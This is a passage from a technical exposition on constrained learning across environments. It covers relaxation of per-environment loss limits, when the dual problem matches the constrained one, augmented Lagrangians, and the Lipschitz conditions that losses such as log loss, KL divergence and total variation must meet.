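At the solution, loosening a limit slightly further would raise the penalty h by as much as it would lower the objective. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective would fall, so a positive relaxation satisfies ∂h/∂u_e = λ_e. For the quadratic penalty h(u) = (β/2) Σ_e u_e², this gives u_e = λ_e/β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives, so the limits that are hardest to meet loosen most. In dual ascent, only the excess changes. It becomes R_e(f) − τ_e − λ_e/β, and the last term stops the multipliers from growing forever.

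| Threshold τ | β | w | Relaxation, environment 1 | Relaxation, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (impossible) | 1 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 (impossible) | 100 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.25 (possible) | 1 | 1.37 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2.25 (possible) | 100 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.005 |

The method also loosens feasible limits. A quadratic cost is almost flat near zero, so it loosens any limit with a positive multiplier at least a little. A linear cost γ Σ_e u_e leaves a limit unchanged as long as its multiplier is below γ, and the multipliers never exceed γ. *Everywhere Learning* shows that capping the multipliers corresponds to this kind of relaxation, which tends to loosen only a few limits. If every risk ends up at or above its original threshold, the linear cost gives the same model as a fixed penalty with weight γ.

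Other work applies relaxation to limits finer than one per environment. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits the error at each time step of a forecast, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a limit for each example.

Hounie and colleagues tested relaxation in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client is an environment, and the limit keeps its loss from exceeding the average over clients by more than a small margin. The clients had different mixtures of image classes. The limits were hardest to meet for clients with many examples of rare classes, and relaxation loosened those limits most. To compare the strict and relaxed methods, they ranked the clients by test accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank.

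| Images and imbalance between classes | Clients that did better with relaxation | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ratio 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10, ratio 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ratio 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ratio 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Under the relaxed method, most clients gained a little and a few lost a lot. Hounie and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to keep a few difficult clients from holding back the rest, but it is the wrong trade for someone who set the limits to protect the worst environment. The strict method did not fully protect those clients either, and some of them exceeded their limits on test data by more than they did under the relaxed method. Letting a limit loosen as its multiplier grows is reasonable if the limit is a guess, but if it is the largest error that patients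 at a hospital should face, a growing multiplier is a reason to collect more data from that hospital or not use the model there.

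## When does the dual give the same answer as the constrained problem?

Methods that adjust multipliers solve the dual problem. By weak duality, its optimal value D is at most P, the smallest regulariser value among models that meet the loss limits. The dual can replace the constrained problem if D equals P and the model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers also meets the limits, which D = P alone does not guarantee.

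### Convex problems with room to spare

With a single environment, plotting the models shows why convexity helps. Each model is a point, with its loss on the horizontal axis and its regulariser on the vertical axis. For a given multiplier λ, models with the same Lagrangian value lie on a line of slope −λ, and that value is the line's height at the loss threshold τ. Minimising the Lagrangian means finding the lowest such line that passes through a model. The dual problem is to choose λ so that this lowest line is as high as possible at τ.

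If the regulariser and the loss are convex, the smallest attainable regulariser is a convex function of the threshold. A convex function has a line touching it from below at every point inside the range where it is finite. The line that touches at τ has height P there, and its slope gives the multiplier, so D = P. Strict feasibility (Slater's condition) puts τ inside the range, because a model with a loss below the limit would also meet a slightly lower limit. The same argument applies to several environments.

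Strict feasibility also keeps the multipliers from becoming too large. Suppose a model f_s stays at least ξ below the threshold in every environment. Its Lagrangian value is an upper bound on the dual function:

d(λ) ≤ Ω(f_s) − ξ Σ_e λ_e

At the optimal multipliers, the left side equals P, so the multipliers sum to at most (Ω(f_s) − P)/ξ. In the running example with τ = 2.25, the model w = 2 has a margin of 1.25 and a regulariser of 2, so the bound is (2 − 1.125)/1.25 = 0.7. The actual sum is 0.5.

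In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias derive a similar bound without assuming convexity. If the objective and the excesses over the limits all lie between −M and M, the optimal multipliers add up to at most 2M/ξ. With M = 1 and a margin of ξ = 0.05, their sum is at most 40. For multipliers computed from a large enough sample, the bound is twice as large, because sampling error can reduce the margin by up to half.

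At τ = 1 in the running example, strict feasibility fails, because only w = 2 meets the limits and it has no room to spare. For w = 2 to minimise the Lagrangian, its derivative there must be zero:

2 + 2λ_1 − 2λ_2 = 0

Every pair (λ, 1 + λ) with λ ≥ 0 satisfies this and gives the dual value 2, which equals P, so the gap is zero. But the optimal multipliers have no upper bound, because raising both by the same amount pushes w equally in opposite directions.

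In other cases no optimal multiplier exists. If we keep only environment 1 and set its threshold to 0, then w must be 1 and P = 0.5. The dual function is λ/(1 + 2λ), which approaches 0.5 as λ grows but never reaches it. Dual ascent therefore raises the multiplier forever, even though w = 1 meets the limit. A convex problem can even have a positive gap between P and D. For example, if we minimise e^(−y) subject to √(x² + y²) − x ≤ 0, the constraint forces y = 0, so P = 1. But for any multiplier, the Lagrangian gets arbitrarily close to 0 as y grows and x grows much faster, so D = 0.

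The min-max form doesn't have this difficulty. In its epigraph form, any model is strictly feasible when t is larger than the model's worst-case risk, and the multipliers always sum to 1.

### Three models and no right weight

Without convexity, strict feasibility no longer guarantees that the dual gives the same answer as the constrained problem. Suppose there are only three models, one environment and a threshold of 1.

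| Model | Regulariser | Loss | Lagrangian | Lagrangian at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | λ | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B and C meet the limit, and C has the smaller regulariser, so P = 0.6. The dual function is the smallest of λ, 1 − λ and 0.6. Its maximum is 0.5, at λ = 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.1. B is strictly feasible, so Slater's condition holds.

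No fixed weight selects C, because either λ or 1 − λ is always at most 0.5. In the picture, C lies above the line from A to B, so a line sliding down touches C before it reaches its lowest position. If C had a regulariser of 0.4, it would lie below the line from A to B, any λ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it, and the gap would vanish. The three points would still not form a convex set, so non-convexity alone does not imply a gap. The gap is larger in the example with sin x and cos x by Ramirez and colleagues, where the constrained value is 0.8 and the dual value is 0.4 at ε = 0.6.

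Dual ascent does not converge here. With a step size of 0.2, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.6 while the method returns A, whose loss is 1 above the limit. The method then returns B, whose loss is 1 below the limit, and the multiplier falls back to 0.4. After that, the method keeps alternating between A and B.

A random choice between A and B reaches the dual value. If a coin toss picks the model for each prediction, the expected loss is 1 and the expected regulariser is 0.5. The dual value is the best that any random mixture can reach, because mixing can produce every point on the line between A and B. Some methods for fair classification therefore return randomised classifiers, and as Rahimi and colleagues point out, their guarantees apply to the mixture. A mixture of hospital models would meet its limit on average, but a patient whose case goes to model A would face a loss of 2. The mixture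 can also give two identical patients different answers, and someone has to store and run all its models.

### How rich classes close the gap

A large class of models can imitate the coin toss without randomness. Instead of choosing between two predictors f and g by chance, a model can use f for inputs in some region Z and g for all others. The result is called a splice, and its risk in environment e is

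R_e(splice) = R_e(g) + ν_e(Z), where ν_e(Z) = E_e[ (ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(g(x), y)) · 1(x in Z) ]

The factor 1(x in Z) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If Z is empty, ν_e(Z) is zero and the splice is g, and if Z contains every input, the splice is f. To imitate an even coin toss, we need a single region Z where ν_e(Z) is exactly half of R_e(f) − R_e(g) in every environment. This is hard to satisfy because a region with half of the images from one hospital may contain a third of those from another.

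Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a region exists if the input distribution is nonatomic, which for ordinary numerical inputs means that no single input has positive probability. The theorem says that for any finite list of quantities like ν_e, the vectors of their values over all regions Z form a convex set. This set contains the vectors for the empty region and the whole space, so it also contains every point between them, including the midpoint. The risk vectors that the class can attain therefore also form a convex set, even if the losses are not convex, so the argument with the touching line works again and the gap is zero under strict feasibility.

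Inputs with a probability density are nonatomic, and the theorem places no condition on the labels. But a questionnaire with five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible inputs, and a splice must treat everyone with the same answers alike, so it may not reach the midpoint.

The objective must also be an average over inputs, so that splicing averages it too. The mean divergence from an existing model qualifies if the average is over a fixed distribution of inputs. A norm of the parameters does not, because the norm of a splice is not a weighted average of the norms of its parts. The theorem therefore does not show that the gap is zero when the objective is a parameter norm.

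The class must also contain all splices of its members, a property called decomposability. The class of all measurable functions is decomposable, but classes of smooth functions and networks with a fixed number of parameters are not. To handle networks, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2022) compares the network with a richer class of functions in which the duality gap is zero. It shows that the network's gap is bounded by an error that depends on how well the network can approximate the richer class, provided that the problem is strictly feasible, the losses are bounded and change gradually with the prediction, and the inputs are nonatomic. More data reduce the sampling error but not this approximation error.

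If the losses are convex in the prediction, averaging can replace splicing, because the average of two models' predictions has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. *Everywhere Learning*, which limits the loss on almost every individual input, uses averaging. It assumes that the network class can closely approximate averages of its members, and shows that the duality gap shrinks as the approximation improves.

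Rahimi and colleagues remove the approximation error by taking their models from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class that can grow without limit. Its functions are weighted sums of a fixed similarity function, such as a bell curve. These functions are smooth, so they cannot jump from one predictor to another at the edge of a region, but they can come arbitrarily close to any such splice. Since the risks change continuously with the predictor, the smallest Lagrangian value at every choice of multipliers is the same as for the class that contains the splices, so the duality gap is still zero. With a finite sample, the researchers limit the norm of the function and relax the limit as the sample grows.

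### The right value but the wrong model

A zero gap means only that P and D are equal. If the three-model example also includes all splices of A and B, and their losses and regularisers are averages over inputs, then an even splice has a loss of 1 and a regulariser of 0.5, so P = D = 0.5. But at λ = 0.5, A, B and every splice of them have the same Lagrangian value, so a method that minimises the Lagrangian may return A, whose loss exceeds the limit by 1.

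Even when the problem is convex, minimising the Lagrangian at the best multiplier can give a model that exceeds the loss limit. With the regulariser |w|, the loss |w − 1| and a limit of 0.5, the constrained solution is w = 0.5 and the best multiplier is 1. At that multiplier, the Lagrangian |w| + |w − 1| − 0.5 is the same for every w between 0 and 1, so w = 0 is also a minimiser, although its loss is 1. A strongly convex objective, such as w²/2, prevents this because the Lagrangian then has only one minimiser. *Everywhere Learning* proves that the constrained and dual rules return the same model if the objective is strongly convex and both the class and the constraint losses are convex.

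For non-convex classes it proves less. At least one minimiser of the Lagrangian satisfies its bounds, but others may not. The bound on the objective also includes the multiplier-weighted room below the limits, which one can compute after training. The same quantity is useful in the constrained form. If f minimises the Lagrangian at λ, then

Ω(f) = d(λ) + Σ_e λ_e (τ_e − R_e(f))

Since d(λ) is at most P, the regulariser of a feasible f exceeds the optimum by at most Σ_e λ_e (τ_e − R_e(f)). For B in the original example, this sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the true excess is 0.4. The check requires an exact minimiser, which training a network does not guarantee.

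Elenter and colleagues explain why the final model often does well in practice even though theory calls for a random mixture. A loss can be convex in the predictions without being convex in the network's parameters, so they treat training the network as an approximation to a convex problem over functions. Suppose, for example, that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the predictions with constant μ. Then a single function minimises it, and any network whose Lagrangian value is within δ of the minimum makes predictions within √(2δ/μ) of that function's. For μ = 1 and δ = 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1. A rich enough network therefore nearly satisfies the limits whichever minimiser training finds. This argument does not cover losses that are not convex in the prediction, such as the error rate.

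For such losses, Rahimi and colleagues use the slopes of the dual function at the best multipliers to measure how far the returned model can miss the loss limits. The excess risks R_e(f) − τ_e of any Lagrangian minimiser form one such slope. If the dual function is smooth at that point, it has only one slope, so all minimisers have the same risks and are feasible. At a kink it has many slopes. In the three-model example, they range from −1, the excess risk of B, to 1, the excess risk of A, and include 0, the excess risk a solution must have in any environment with a positive multiplier.

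The closure-realisation gap is the largest distance from any slope s to the nearest excess vector of an actual minimiser:

ε* = max over slopes s of min over minimisers f of max_e |R_e(f) − τ_e − s_e|

The duality gap is zero for a class that contains all splices, but it can be positive for smooth functions. Rahimi and colleagues construct a case with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a loss that favours predictions of −0.5 and 0.5.

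| Predictor | Objective | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 on half of the inputs, 0.5 on the rest | −0.125 | 0 |

The third predictor is optimal, and at the best multiplier all three have the same Lagrangian value. A continuous function can't make the jump, and the intermediate predictions have a higher Lagrangian value. The only continuous minimisers are the two constants, so ε* is 0.25. Although the duality gap is zero, even with unlimited data the method may return a model close to the second constant, whose loss exceeds the limit by 0.25.

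The main theorem shows that, with enough data, the returned model's loss exceeds each domain's limit by at most ε* plus an arbitrarily small error. The objective exceeds P by at most a multiple of ε*. The bound on the objective can be very loose. In the constructed case, it allows an excess of 2, while the feasible constant is 0.125 above the optimum.

The guarantee for the returned model needs an extra assumption, that the minimisers found on samples approach those for the true distributions. Rahimi and colleagues offer a general test for this assumption, but it requires a single best prediction for almost every input, and ε* is always zero when that holds. For a positive ε*, they have only the constructed case, which they verified by hand. They also acknowledge that if the norm restriction were relaxed faster, the method could approximate the splice and the violation would shrink. The size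 of the actual violation therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the problem.

### Adding a squared term

The augmented Lagrangian, which damped the oscillating multipliers in earlier examples, can also close the duality gap. *AL-CoLe* uses a version for inequality limits. With g_e = R_e(f) − τ_e and a strength α > 0, it is

Ω(f) + Σ_e [ max(0, λ_e + 2αg_e)² − λ_e² ] / (4α)

If λ_e + 2αg_e is positive, the term for environment e equals λ_e g_e + αg_e², the usual Lagrangian term plus a squared penalty. Otherwise it is the constant −λ_e²/(4α), so reducing a loss that is already far below its limit does not lower the term further.

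With λ = 0 in the original three-model example, the values are α for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C, so any α above 0.6 selects C. The augmented dual value is 0.6, the same as P. In the picture, a curve replaces the sliding line and can touch C, which a straight line could not.

The multiplier is still useful, because a squared penalty is weak near the limit. A fourth model with a regulariser of 0.5 and a loss of 1.1 would have a value of 0.5 + 0.01α at λ = 0, so C would be the best choice only if α were above 10. With λ = 1, an α of 1 is enough, because C then has a value of 0.6, the fourth model 0.61, B 0.75 and A 2.

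*AL-CoLe* proves that the gap is zero under mild conditions. The objective must be bounded below, the losses continuous and bounded, and the set of parameters closed. The set of parameters that nearly meet the limits and give a nearly optimal objective must also be closed and bounded. The theorem does not require a rich class or nonatomic data.

To guarantee finite optimal values of λ and α, *AL-CoLe* further assumes that the losses are twice differentiable in the parameters, that the gradients of the active limits are linearly independent, and that the Lagrangian curves upwards at the solution in every direction that keeps to the limits. The last condition fails if other equally good solutions lie right next to this one, as often happens in large networks. These assumptions are not necessary, since finite optimal values exist in the three-model example, where nothing is differentiable.

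The models' violations of the loss limits on the training data also shrink to zero if successive training stages get ever closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, and α and the multipliers approach the dual optimum in a suitable way. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the objective approaches its optimum. There is no need to average or randomise over earlier models. The weak point is the inner minimisation, because nobody can guarantee that training a neural network finds a global minimum.

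*AL-CoLe* tests the method on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The constraints limit how much predictions may change when someone's recorded gender or race changes. With the same settings, the augmented method had steadier multipliers and a slightly more accurate final model than the ordinary method. The share of predictions that changed with gender was 1.5%, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method. Randomising over the ordinary method's models gave similar accuracy and fairness to the augmented method's final model. This suggests that the ordinary method's main problem in this test was its unstable last model, but the test does not show whether a duality gap also contributed.

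### Is the squared term necessary?

*AL-CoLe* holds that the non-convexity of neural networks prevents a zero duality gap, so the ordinary Lagrangian needs a correction. Rahimi and colleagues reply that the ordinary Lagrangian already has a zero gap over a rich enough class. They also object that the augmented method relies on restrictive second-order conditions and adds a parameter to tune, which can make the problem badly conditioned.

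The two theorems are compatible because they concern different classes. *AL-CoLe* fixes a network and defines P as the best value that network can reach. Rahimi and colleagues define P as the best value over a class that can approximate any function. Without splices, the three-model example behaves like the fixed network, with a gap of 0.1, and only the augmented version finds C. Once all splices are available, the ordinary dual gives the right value.

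The squared term can still help find the right model in a rich class. In the splice example with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it raises the value of A and B to 0.6. The even splice stays at 0.5 because its excess is zero, so the squared term breaks the tie in favour of a feasible model.

The same calculation applies to Rahimi and colleagues' example. With α = 0.1, the squared term adds about 0.006 to the value of each constant. A continuous function that switches from −0.5 to 0.5 symmetrically around the middle has no excess, and its transition adds to its value at most an eighth of the share of inputs that the transition covers. If the transition covers less than 5% of the inputs, the function has a lower value than both constants, and it is feasible and nearly optimal. For a rich class, the squared term is therefore unnecessary for the optimal value, but it can remove a violation that the ordinary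 Lagrangian leaves in place.

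## Which Lipschitz conditions are needed, and what does each one do?

The duality gap is zero for some rich classes of functions, but a network can only approximate those classes. We need two Lipschitz conditions to bound the effect of this approximation. One limits how much a small change in the predictions can change each loss, and the other limits how much a small change in the thresholds can change the smallest attainable regulariser. A loss can also be Lipschitz in the input data, and a risk can be Lipschitz in a description of the environment, such as a camera's angle, but these conditions matter only when there are too many environments to list.

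### From predictions to losses

Let F be a rich class in which the duality gap is zero, and let H be the class of functions that the network can represent, which is part of F. Suppose that for every function f in F there is a network h with

E_e|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every environment e

If the loss has Lipschitz constant K in the prediction, then

|R_e(h) − R_e(f)| ≤ E_e|ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)| ≤ K · E_e|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ Kε

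Suppose also that replacing f with h changes the regulariser by at most Kε. This holds, for example, if the regulariser is the mean distance between the model's predictions and those of an existing model, and that distance also has Lipschitz constant K.

Write P_F(τ) and P_H(τ) for the smallest regulariser in each class at the thresholds τ_e, and D_H(τ) for the dual value of the network's problem. The proof builds a feasible network in five steps:

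1. Tighten every threshold from τ_e to τ_e − Kε.
2. Solve the tightened problem over F. Its solution f_t has the regulariser P_F(τ − Kε).
3. Choose a network h within ε of f_t in every environment.
4. Check the original limits. Since R_e(h) ≤ R_e(f_t) + Kε ≤ τ_e, the network is feasible.
5. Add the change in the regulariser, which gives P_H(τ) ≤ P_F(τ − Kε) + Kε.

It remains to bound the cost of tightening. Let μ_e be the optimal multipliers of the tightened problem. Its duality gap is zero, so

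P_F(τ − Kε) = min over f in F of [ Ω(f) + Σ_e μ_e (R_e(f) − τ_e) ] + Kε Σ_e μ_e

The minimum on the right is the original dual function at μ, which is at most P_F(τ) by weak duality. Tightening therefore raises the optimal value by at most Kε Σ_e μ_e.

The network's dual value is at least P_F(τ), because minimising the Lagrangian over fewer models cannot give a smaller result. Putting everything together,

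P_F(τ) ≤ D_H(τ) ≤ P_H(τ) ≤ P_F(τ) + Kε(1 + Σ_e μ_e)

The network's duality gap is therefore at most Kε(1 + Σ_e μ_e). *Everywhere Learning* follows the same steps for limits on individual inputs, while Robey and colleagues reach a similar bound by perturbing the dual problem.

With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 20, the bound is 0.21, of which 0.01 comes from the change in the regulariser and 0.20 from the tightening. Suppose some model stays 0.05 below every original threshold, and its regulariser is 0.8 above the tightened optimum. Tightening reduces its margin to 0.04, so by the earlier bound the multipliers add up to at most 0.8/0.04 = 20. If ε were 0.04, the margin would be only 0.01. With the same difference of 0.8, the multipliers could add up to 80 and the bound would be 3.24, about 15 times as large. If ε reached 0.05, the proof would fail, because this model would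 no longer be strictly feasible for the tightened problem.

The running example shows how loose the bound can be. Let F contain all predictions w between 1 and 3, and suppose the network can predict only multiples of 0.2, so ε = 0.1. On this range the risks have Lipschitz constant 4 and the regulariser w²/2 has Lipschitz constant 3. Tightening the threshold from 2.25 to 1.85 moves the solution from w = 1.5 to about 1.64, with a multiplier of 0.60. The nearest allowed prediction, 1.6, has a risk of 1.96 in environment 2 and meets the original limit. The bound allows the regulariser to exceed its optimum of 1.125 by 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.54. The actual excess is 0.155, since w = 1.6 gives 1.28. The dual value is 1.135, so the duality gap is 0.145.

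The network must be close to f_t under every environment's distribution. If an environment supplies a share π_e of the data, an average error of ε on the pooled data guarantees only that the error in that environment is at most ε/π_e. For a hospital with 5% of the data, a pooled error of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.2, so when K = 1 its threshold would have to tighten by 0.2 instead of 0.01. For a hospital without any data, the pooled error gives no bound unless we assume something about its inputs.

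### Regularisers that the proof does not cover

Two networks can make the same predictions even though their parameters have very different norms. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and about 10,000.

A better approximation can require a larger norm. Suppose f_t jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is the smooth curve 1/(1 + exp(−kx)). Its average error is about 0.69/k. An error of 0.01 requires k ≈ 69 and a squared norm of about 4,800, while an error of 0.001 requires a squared norm of about 480,000. Step 5 of the proof fails because the regulariser grows as ε shrinks.

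Entropy can also change a lot when predictions barely change. A constant prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, but predictions that take 1,024 equally likely values within 0.01 of that constant have an entropy of 10 bits. The proof covers expected losses and mean distances between predictions, so an objective that is a norm or an entropy needs a different argument.

*Everywhere Learning* illustrates its constraints with an objective of this kind. It fits a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave while minimising its variation, the total amount by which it rises and falls. A curve can stay within 0.01 of another and still have much more variation if it wiggles often enough. The example doesn't need the approximation bound, though, because the problem is convex in the polynomial's coefficients.

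### From thresholds to the regulariser

The value function P(τ) gives the smallest attainable regulariser for each choice of thresholds. With a common threshold in the running example, it is

P(τ) = (3 − √τ)²/2 for τ from 1 to 9

Its slope is −(3 − √τ)/(2√τ).

| Threshold τ | Smallest regulariser P(τ) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | infinite, because no model is feasible | none |
| 1 | 2 | −1 (to the right) |
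| 2.25 | 1.125 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 9 and above | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 2.25 the slope is minus the sum of the multipliers found earlier, 0 and 0.5. To see why multipliers act as slopes, suppose the duality gap is zero, let λ be optimal at τ, and loosen each limit by u_e ≥ 0. Any model f that meets the loosened limits satisfies

P(τ) ≤ Ω(f) + Σ_e λ_e (R_e(f) − τ_e) ≤ Ω(f) + Σ_e λ_e u_e

Taking the best such model gives

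P(τ + u) ≥ P(τ) − Σ_e λ_e u_e

Loosening every limit by the same amount u therefore lowers the optimal regulariser by at most u times the total multiplier. If the total multiplier is 20 and u is 0.001, the reduction is at most 0.02. When the total multiplier is small, the relaxed problem has nearly the same optimal value as the original.

This is useful when we estimate risks from a sample. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true risk for every model. A model that meets the limits on the sample then has true risks of at most τ_e + δ, so its regulariser value cannot be more than δ Σ_e λ_e below the true optimum. If Σ_e λ_e is large, a small sampling error could make the optimum look much lower than it is.

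Bounding how much the optimum rises when a limit is tightened requires the multipliers at the new thresholds, so the approximation bound contains μ instead of λ. In the running example, moving τ from 2.25 to 1.85 raises the optimum by 0.22. The old multiplier gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is too low, while the new one gives a valid upper bound of 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24.

The value function can also have an infinite slope at the edge of the feasible range. Suppose only environment 1 matters and we require w to be exactly 1. We can write this as (w − 1)² ≤ 0 or as |w − 1| ≤ 0. Relaxing the two versions to a margin of γ gives

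(1 − √γ)²/2 for the squared distance, and (1 − γ)²/2 for the absolute distance

The squared and absolute requirements are identical when they hold exactly, but allowing a small margin γ changes the optimal value by different amounts. At γ = 0.0001, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.490 in the squared version and to 0.4999 in the absolute version. Near γ = 0, the value function has no finite Lipschitz constant in the squared version and has constant 1 in the absolute version. Robey and colleagues, who relax an exact requirement of this kind, acknowledge that the value function need not be Lipschitz. When the duality gap is zero and an optimal multiplier exists, they bound the effect of the margin by γ times the total multiplier.

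If there is a duality gap, the multipliers measure the sensitivity of the dual value only, so *Everywhere Learning* states its sensitivity result for the dual value. In the earlier example with three models, the optimal multiplier at τ = 1 is 0.5, which means that raising the threshold to 2 can lower the dual value by at most 0.5. The dual value falls by exactly that much, from 0.5 to 0. The smallest regulariser falls further, from 0.6 to 0, because model A becomes feasible. The smallest regulariser is also a discontinuous function of the threshold. Lowering the threshold just below 1 excludes model C and raises the smallest regulariser from 0.6 to 1.

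Some relaxations can do harm even when the total multiplier is small. *Everywhere Learning* gives an example in which we minimise (θ − 1)² while keeping θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, with a value of 1 and a total multiplier of 2. Loosening every limit by 0.1 lowers the value to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, which is within the bound of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. But the whole multiplier is at x = 0, and a sample drops every limit below its smallest x. If values near 0 are rare enough, even a large sample may miss the limits that matter. With the distribution function F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x), one value in 100 lies below about 0.18 and one in 10,000 below about 0.10, so a hundred times as much data doesn't even halve the typical smallest x. If there are only a few environments, we can avoid this problem by deliberately sampling from each one.

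### Which losses and distances qualify?

The square loss is Lipschitz only when the errors are bounded. If the labels have a known range, we can bound the errors by clipping predictions to that range, which never increases the loss. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it is Lipschitz without a limit on the predictions, but it gives less weight to large errors than the square loss does.

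The log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Its slope is −1/p. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.3, about 256 times the change in p. The loss is unbounded as p approaches zero, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all probabilities.

A network usually computes a raw score, or logit, and then converts it into a probability. With two labels, the log loss then becomes the logistic loss, which has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of the logit. With more labels, the log loss has constant 2 if we measure distance between logit vectors by the largest change in any one logit. The loss is still unbounded, and the network must now approximate the logits of the ideal function, which can be much harder than approximating its probabilities. For example, the probabilities 0.999 and 0.9999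 differ by less than 0.001, but their logits are 6.9 and 9.2.

The KL divergence is also unbounded. Compare a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) with one of (0.99, 0.01). The divergence of the first from the second is 1.61, and it rises to 3.91 if the small probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Logits only partly solve the problem. For two predictions with logits a and b, and p the probability that corresponds to a, the slope of KL in a is

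p(1 − p)(a − b)

At a = 0 the slope is −b/4, which is unbounded because b can be any real number. If both logits, a and b, stay between −5 and 5, the absolute value of the slope is at most 2.5. When the second distribution is a fixed reference model that gives every output a positive probability, the divergence is bounded, but its slope with respect to the new model's probability of an output still becomes infinite as that probability approaches zero.

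Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

Total variation distance is convex, lies between 0 and 1, and is zero only when the two predictions agree. By the triangle inequality, changing p to p′ and q to q′ changes the distance by at most TV(p, p′) + TV(q, q′). It therefore meets all the conditions on a distance. In the previous comparison it rises only from 0.49 to 0.4999, so it barely distinguishes an unlikely label from a nearly impossible one. Whether that is a weakness depends on how much such differences matter in the application.

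A limit on KL also limits total variation, because Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). Robey and colleagues' default limit on the mean KL divergence is 0.025, which allows a mean total variation distance of up to 0.11. When KL is near zero, a small KL margin can therefore correspond to a much larger change in probabilities, as with the squared distance in the previous example.

| Loss or distance | Bounded? | Lipschitz constant |
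|---|---|---|
| Square loss, ½(ŷ − y)² | only for bounded errors | largest possible error |
| Absolute error | only for bounded errors | 1 |
| Log loss, in the probability | no | 1/δ if p is at least δ |
| Log loss with two labels, in the logit | no | 1 |
| KL between two predictions | no | none without a limit on the probabilities or logits |
| Total variation with two labels | yes, at most 1 | 1 for each prediction |
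| Error rate | yes, at most 1 | none |
| Hinge loss, in the score | no | 1 |

The error rate fails the Lipschitz condition because an arbitrarily small change in the score can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A designer can limit errors by limiting the hinge loss instead. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so an average hinge loss of 0.1 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%.

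### What clipping and smoothing repair

Replacing p with 0.01 whenever p is smaller limits the log loss to at most 4.6 and gives it a Lipschitz constant of 100. But the clipped loss is flat below 0.01, so the worst mistakes provide no training signal. It is also no longer convex in p, because it stays flat and then falls. At p = 0.0001, the clipped loss is 4.6 while the original is 9.2, so a limit on the clipped loss is not a limit on the original log loss.

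Smoothing the probabilities avoids the flat part of the loss. With two labels, we can replace p with 0.98p + 0.01, which lies between 0.01 and 0.99. The loss remains convex, with a maximum of 4.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 98, and it still gives a training signal at p = 0. Its minimum is 0.01, so no threshold can be lower than that. If the model also predicts with the smoothed probabilities after training, the training loss is the true log loss of its predictions.

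The Lipschitz constant is still large after either repair. With K = 98 and ε = 0.01, the proof would tighten each threshold by 0.98, which is more than the log loss of always answering 50% (0.69). The guarantee would be valid but useless until the approximation became much better. Total variation needs only a milder repair. Its only difficulty for gradient methods is the kink at zero, and replacing |u| with √(u² + s²) − s smooths it. This does not raise the Lipschitz constant, and with two labels and s = 0.01 it understates the distance by at most 0.01.

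The five-step proof uses the Lipschitz condition only between f_t and the network near it, so other models can have extreme probabilities without affecting the proof. A loss limit that applies to almost every input, as in *Everywhere Learning*, provides the necessary floor on p, the probability given to the correct label. For example, a log loss of at most 1.5 means that p is at least 0.22, where the slope is at most 4.5. In that paper's experiment with two labels, nearly all test losses were below 1.5 under the strict method. A limit on the average log loss still allows a few probabilities close to zero. The "clipping" in *Everywhere Learning* caps the multipliers and does not make the loss Lipschitz.

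### The assumptions in three papers

In *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train one encoder for an image's meaning, another for its style, and a decoder that combines the two into an image. They limit the distance between an image and a reconstruction made from its meaning and another image's style. Robey and colleagues instead limit the distance between a model's predictions for an input and for the same input transformed to another environment.

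| | Robey and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *Everywhere Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness required | on average, under one underlying distribution | on average, separately for encoders and decoder | on average for the objective, at almost every input for the limits |
| Conditions on losses and distances | convex, Lipschitz, and bounded for finite samples | convex, Lipschitz and bounded | convex, Lipschitz and bounded, with a strongly convex objective |
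| Choice in the experiments | KL divergence as the distance | cross-entropy, and absolute pixel differences as the distance | cross-entropy |

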